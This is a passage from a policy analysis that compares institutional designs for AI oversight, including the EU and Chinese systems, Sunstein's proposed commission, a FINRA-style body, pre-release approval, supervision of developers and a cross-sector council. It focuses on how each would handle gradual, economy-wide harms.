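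The European system is weakest at tracking the total. The AI Office may use the information it gathers from companies under its new powers only to enforce the AI Act. Officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can use that information only if the company agrees, and the AI Office needs the same consent to use theirs. These limits protect companies from having evidence used against them for other purposes, but they make it harder to combine evidence about a slow harm. The shortage of staff may also continue, because the "adequate resources" promised to the Office in the Omnibus are subject to the normal budget process.

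### China's rules and registry

China first regulated particular applications of AI. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules for synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023, and rules for generative AI services in August 2023, less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, led all three sets of rules and wrote them jointly with other ministries.

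The three sets of rules share a registry. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm, including its purpose and the company's own safety assessment. Officials could therefore add rules for a new application without building a new filing system. The registry also gives them a list of many widely used algorithms and the companies behind them, which few other governments have.

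Some of the rules address slow harms directly. Companies may not design recommendation algorithms that addict users or lead them to overspend, and delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns their work. These duties apply even if no incident has occurred. However, the generative AI rules apply to services for the public, so they generally do not cover a firm that uses a model only internally, and its staff could lose their skills without anyone having to file anything.

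The main objection to copying China's system is political control. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and the registry that helps officials find unsafe algorithms also helps them censor. Chinese officials defend the approach as cautious and graded, with stricter supervision for riskier services. A country with independent courts and a free press could keep a registry without the censorship, but it would need a law limiting what officials could do with the filings.

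The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 instead commit the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks. In November 2026 the national planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards would help most with overseeing shared models, because they could cover training and later updates as well as the finished service. To track effects across the economy, somebody would still need to collect figures from the organisations that use AI.

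### Sector regulators with a central support unit

The least disruptive proposal lets each sector regulator keep its powers over its own field and adds a central team of experts that all of them can call on. The team would test models, lend engineers to the regulators and share what it learned, but it could not give them orders.

Regulators could save a lot of money by sharing AI experts. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. At that rate, twenty regulators that each hired five engineers would spend $100 million a year, while a shared team of twenty would cost $20 million.

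A government would first have to know what powers its regulators have. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes that nobody had comprehensively surveyed which existing federal powers could limit the use of AI across the economy, although a 2019 executive order had told agencies to review their own. Such a survey would be useful whatever else Congress did, because it would show which powers agencies lack and which they have but have not used.

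Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, doubts that existing government systems can detect the most serious risks from AI models or judge developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Supporters of a central unit can reply that it would supply the missing expertise. But expertise alone would not ensure that some regulator takes responsibility for a problem that several share. Britain has had a coordinating team since 2023, and the team still cannot make any regulator take on such a problem.

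### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

Sunstein (2026), a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, wants Congress to create a new agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* sketches its design in sixteen notes, which he calls preliminary. The commission would have five members. It could investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, make rules, impose civil penalties, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its penalties and rules. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund the commission.

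Rulemaking power could be valuable for gradual risk because a commission could ask developers, before any incident, how many hospitals or benefits agencies depend on them. Sunstein would also require a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of the commission's creation. If Congress made that report annual, it could track the total effect over time.

Sunstein compares the commission to both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees one industry, and the EPA, which deals with pollution from any industry. A commission like the EPA would suit gradual harm better, but it would also overlap more with existing regulators. In his notes, Sunstein does not settle how it would share work with them. He suggests that it might have to consult the defence and foreign secretaries and the White House budget office, but he names no health, education or labour agency.

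Political control is the hardest problem, and Gadinis warns of it for any new federal agency. Sunstein largely agrees. He thinks Congress is unlikely to make the commission independent now, and suggests that the president might publicly promise not to remove members without cause, though he admits that nobody could enforce the promise. The White House might also bypass a new agency. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that an administration could override any new AI law with export controls, like those applied to Anthropic's models in June, unless Congress limits that power too.

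Ramzanali and Lenhart would give a new agency a wider remit. It would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. It could then act on a few companies' growing market power, which a safety commission might see as another body's responsibility.

### A FINRA for AI

American stockbrokers pay for FINRA, the private body that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. *A FINRA for AI?* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) explains that the leading developers would fund it and independent experts would sit on its board. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised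 the idea.

Thomas, who had proposed something similar in April, gives a fuller design. The private body would write rules, test models and audit developers. A government supervisor, formed from part of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would approve its rules and budget, hear appeals and decide which companies had to join. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could impose its own. Thomas argues that industry can write technical rules faster than civil servants, but that it has no reason to keep doing so unless the government might step in.

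Steele (2026), a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, draws the opposite lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us*. He thinks a self-regulatory body could do a small part of the work but must never replace public regulation, and he worries about locking in rules that favour a few large companies and their investors over the public.

FINRA's record gives him some support. In the first year after it gained the power to mark high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it restricted none, although a consulting firm that advises securities lawyers identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify, Jeremy Kahn reports. Conservatives criticize FINRA too. Burton (2017) of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, describes it in *Reforming FINRA* as "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public". At a congressional hearing in 2023, a senior Republican found it both too powerful and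 too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023).

To guard against capture, Thomas proposes that independent board members outnumber industry's by two or three. But FINRA's board already has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and that has not satisfied FINRA's critics. His funding plan is more promising because no single developer could threaten the budget. The money would come from companies that supply computing, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, go further in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

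The private board could offer some protection from political control. Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. A president could still replace the head of the supervising agency, which would have to approve every rule. American courts generally do not let a private body make binding rules without such approval, so no design can completely remove the government's influence.

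Gadinis would move the standards further from government. He points to the international accounting standards board, which separated from the industry that funded it in 2001. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. However, Gadinis says the board changed because the SEC would not otherwise recognise its rules, so even this model needed a regulator that could withhold recognition. Laws may supply some of that pressure in AI. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

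None of these arrangements would automatically help with gradual harm. Thomas's board would write rules against catastrophic AI risk, and Hassabis's tests would check for dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality. Wilkins (2026), the head of the Roosevelt Institute, argues in *Fear Itself* for public oversight that gives workers and civil society a role. Their involvement might lead a body to look for more kinds of harm, but the statute would also have to let it act on those harms.

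### Approval before release

Any of these bodies could have the power to block a model's public release. Hassabis would move towards this in stages. According to Gadinis, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office with that power. Thomas would extend the approval requirement to models that developers use only internally. Sector regulators would still judge particular products, such as medical devices built on an approved model.

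In theory, delay is a smaller problem than it seems. A 30-day review would take about a sixth of a six-month release cycle, and the developer could work on the next version in the meantime. But the review can be this short partly because it covers few dangers, and each danger legislators add would lengthen it.

Nguyen and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a certificate describes a system on one day, while AI systems change between tests. To address this, Thomas proposes auditing developers throughout a model's life and letting the supervisor suspend a model after release. That would help with the over-agreeable model, since the developer could lose its approval after a bad update.

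A licence that expired would do more to limit slow harms. If developers had to renew every two years, the regulator could ask each time how many essential services relied on the model and whether they could manage without it. The regulator would need to check the answers with those services. It would also hesitate to refuse a renewal once many public bodies depended on the model, so the power to refuse would be most useful early on.

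Downloadable models from abroad are a problem for any approval scheme. Thomas would keep a register of foreign models that had passed American tests and allow companies to deploy only those. He expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals. Jeremy Kahn points out that it would not stop another government from building a dangerous model for its own armed forces.

### Supervising developers as firms

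Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a regulator supervise the few companies that build the most advanced AI. The law could apply to any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research in a year, rather than to each model that passed a threshold. The regulator could then examine how the company manages risk, protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's capital and management rather than approving each loan.

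Supervising a company over time would help with changes too small to show in any one version of a model. A supervisor who had watched the same company for seven years could see its share of public contracts grow, and could require a plan to keep customers running if the service failed or to help them switch providers. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with the severe risks of frontier AI, though, so a legislature would have to add these duties.

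One objection to regulating companies by size is that a small company might build something dangerous, especially as training gets cheaper. Supporters can reply that the law could add a separate test for dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 already combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. The objection is weaker for gradual risk, because a company whose products reach most hospitals and schools is unlikely to stay small.

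Regulatory capture may be harder to avoid because officials would supervise only a handful of companies. They would deal with the same executives year after year, and those companies would be the most likely future employers for anyone with the right skills. Rotating staff would help a little but would also lose some of what they had learned.

### A cross-sector council

A council for AI could copy the bodies that monitor financial stability. Its members would be the heads of the main sector regulators and the competition, data protection and statistics authorities. Each regulator would keep its existing powers. The council would collect figures from all of them, publish the total and decide who should deal with a problem that no regulator was responsible for.

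Suppose each sector's figures showed that about half of its essential services relied on the same developer. No regulator would find its own figure alarming, but the council could see that one failure might disrupt half the country's essential services. It could ask the regulators for health, energy and banking to require backups from different suppliers. It could also arrange for benefits agencies, which often have no sector regulator, to practise working without AI and report the results.

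Thomas rejects using a multi-agency committee to supervise a self-regulatory body because he thinks the American example, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, has proved cumbersome. The council's standards for intervening have also changed with the party in power. Defenders of a council can reply that tracking slow change does not require quick decisions. A committee that needs three months to agree could still respond in time to a trend that takes ten years, even though it would be too slow for a cyberattack.

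The council's authority matters more than its speed. If it could only write reports, each member could keep waiting for the others to act. Requiring members to reply in writing within a set time would make waiting more awkward. A power to give binding directions, which Britain's Financial Policy Committee has on some matters, would go further, but ministers and regulators might resist it because it would let the council commit another body's staff and budget. The council would also need a legal way to obtain evidence whose use is restricted. European law, for example, allows officials to use some evidence only to enforce the AI Act.

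### The designs compared

The table rates the designs as their authors or governments describe them, without the additions suggested above. The council's rating assumes that it has the power to require a written reply.

| Design | Judges uses in context | Oversees the shared model | Assigns unowned problems | Tracks the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU system | Yes, through national and sector authorities | Yes | Partly, where it suspects a breach | Weakly |
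| China's system | Yes, for services to the public | Partly, through filings and assessments | Partly, through a lead regulator | Weakly |
| Sector regulators with a support unit | Yes | Only by testing | No | Only if asked to |
| Sunstein's commission | Unclear | Yes | Partly, by taking on AI problems itself | Partly, through its reports |
| FINRA-style body | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | No |
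| Approval before release | No | Yes, mainly before release | No | No |
| Supervision of large developers | No | Yes, through the company | No | Partly, one company at a time |
| Cross-sector council | Yes, through its members | No | Yes | Yes |

Some arrangements would combine more easily than others. A council and a supervisor of developers would overlap very little, since the supervisor could get from each company some of the facts about dependence that the council would need. A commission and a FINRA-style body would both write rules for the same developers, so a government that created both would have to put one above the other, as the SEC is above FINRA.

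Every extra oversight body adds paperwork. If eight regulators each asked a developer for the same security tests, the developer would answer the same questions eight times, probably with some inconsistencies. A single file of test results that all eight could consult would avoid this. The FDA has suggested a similar filing scheme for models in medical devices.

Combining sector and general oversight can also leave problems that neither body takes responsibility for. If a tutoring model made pupils worse at writing, the schools inspectorate might blame the model, while the developer's supervisor might blame the way schools used it. The council could settle the dispute only if somebody had tested how well the pupils wrote before they started using the model.
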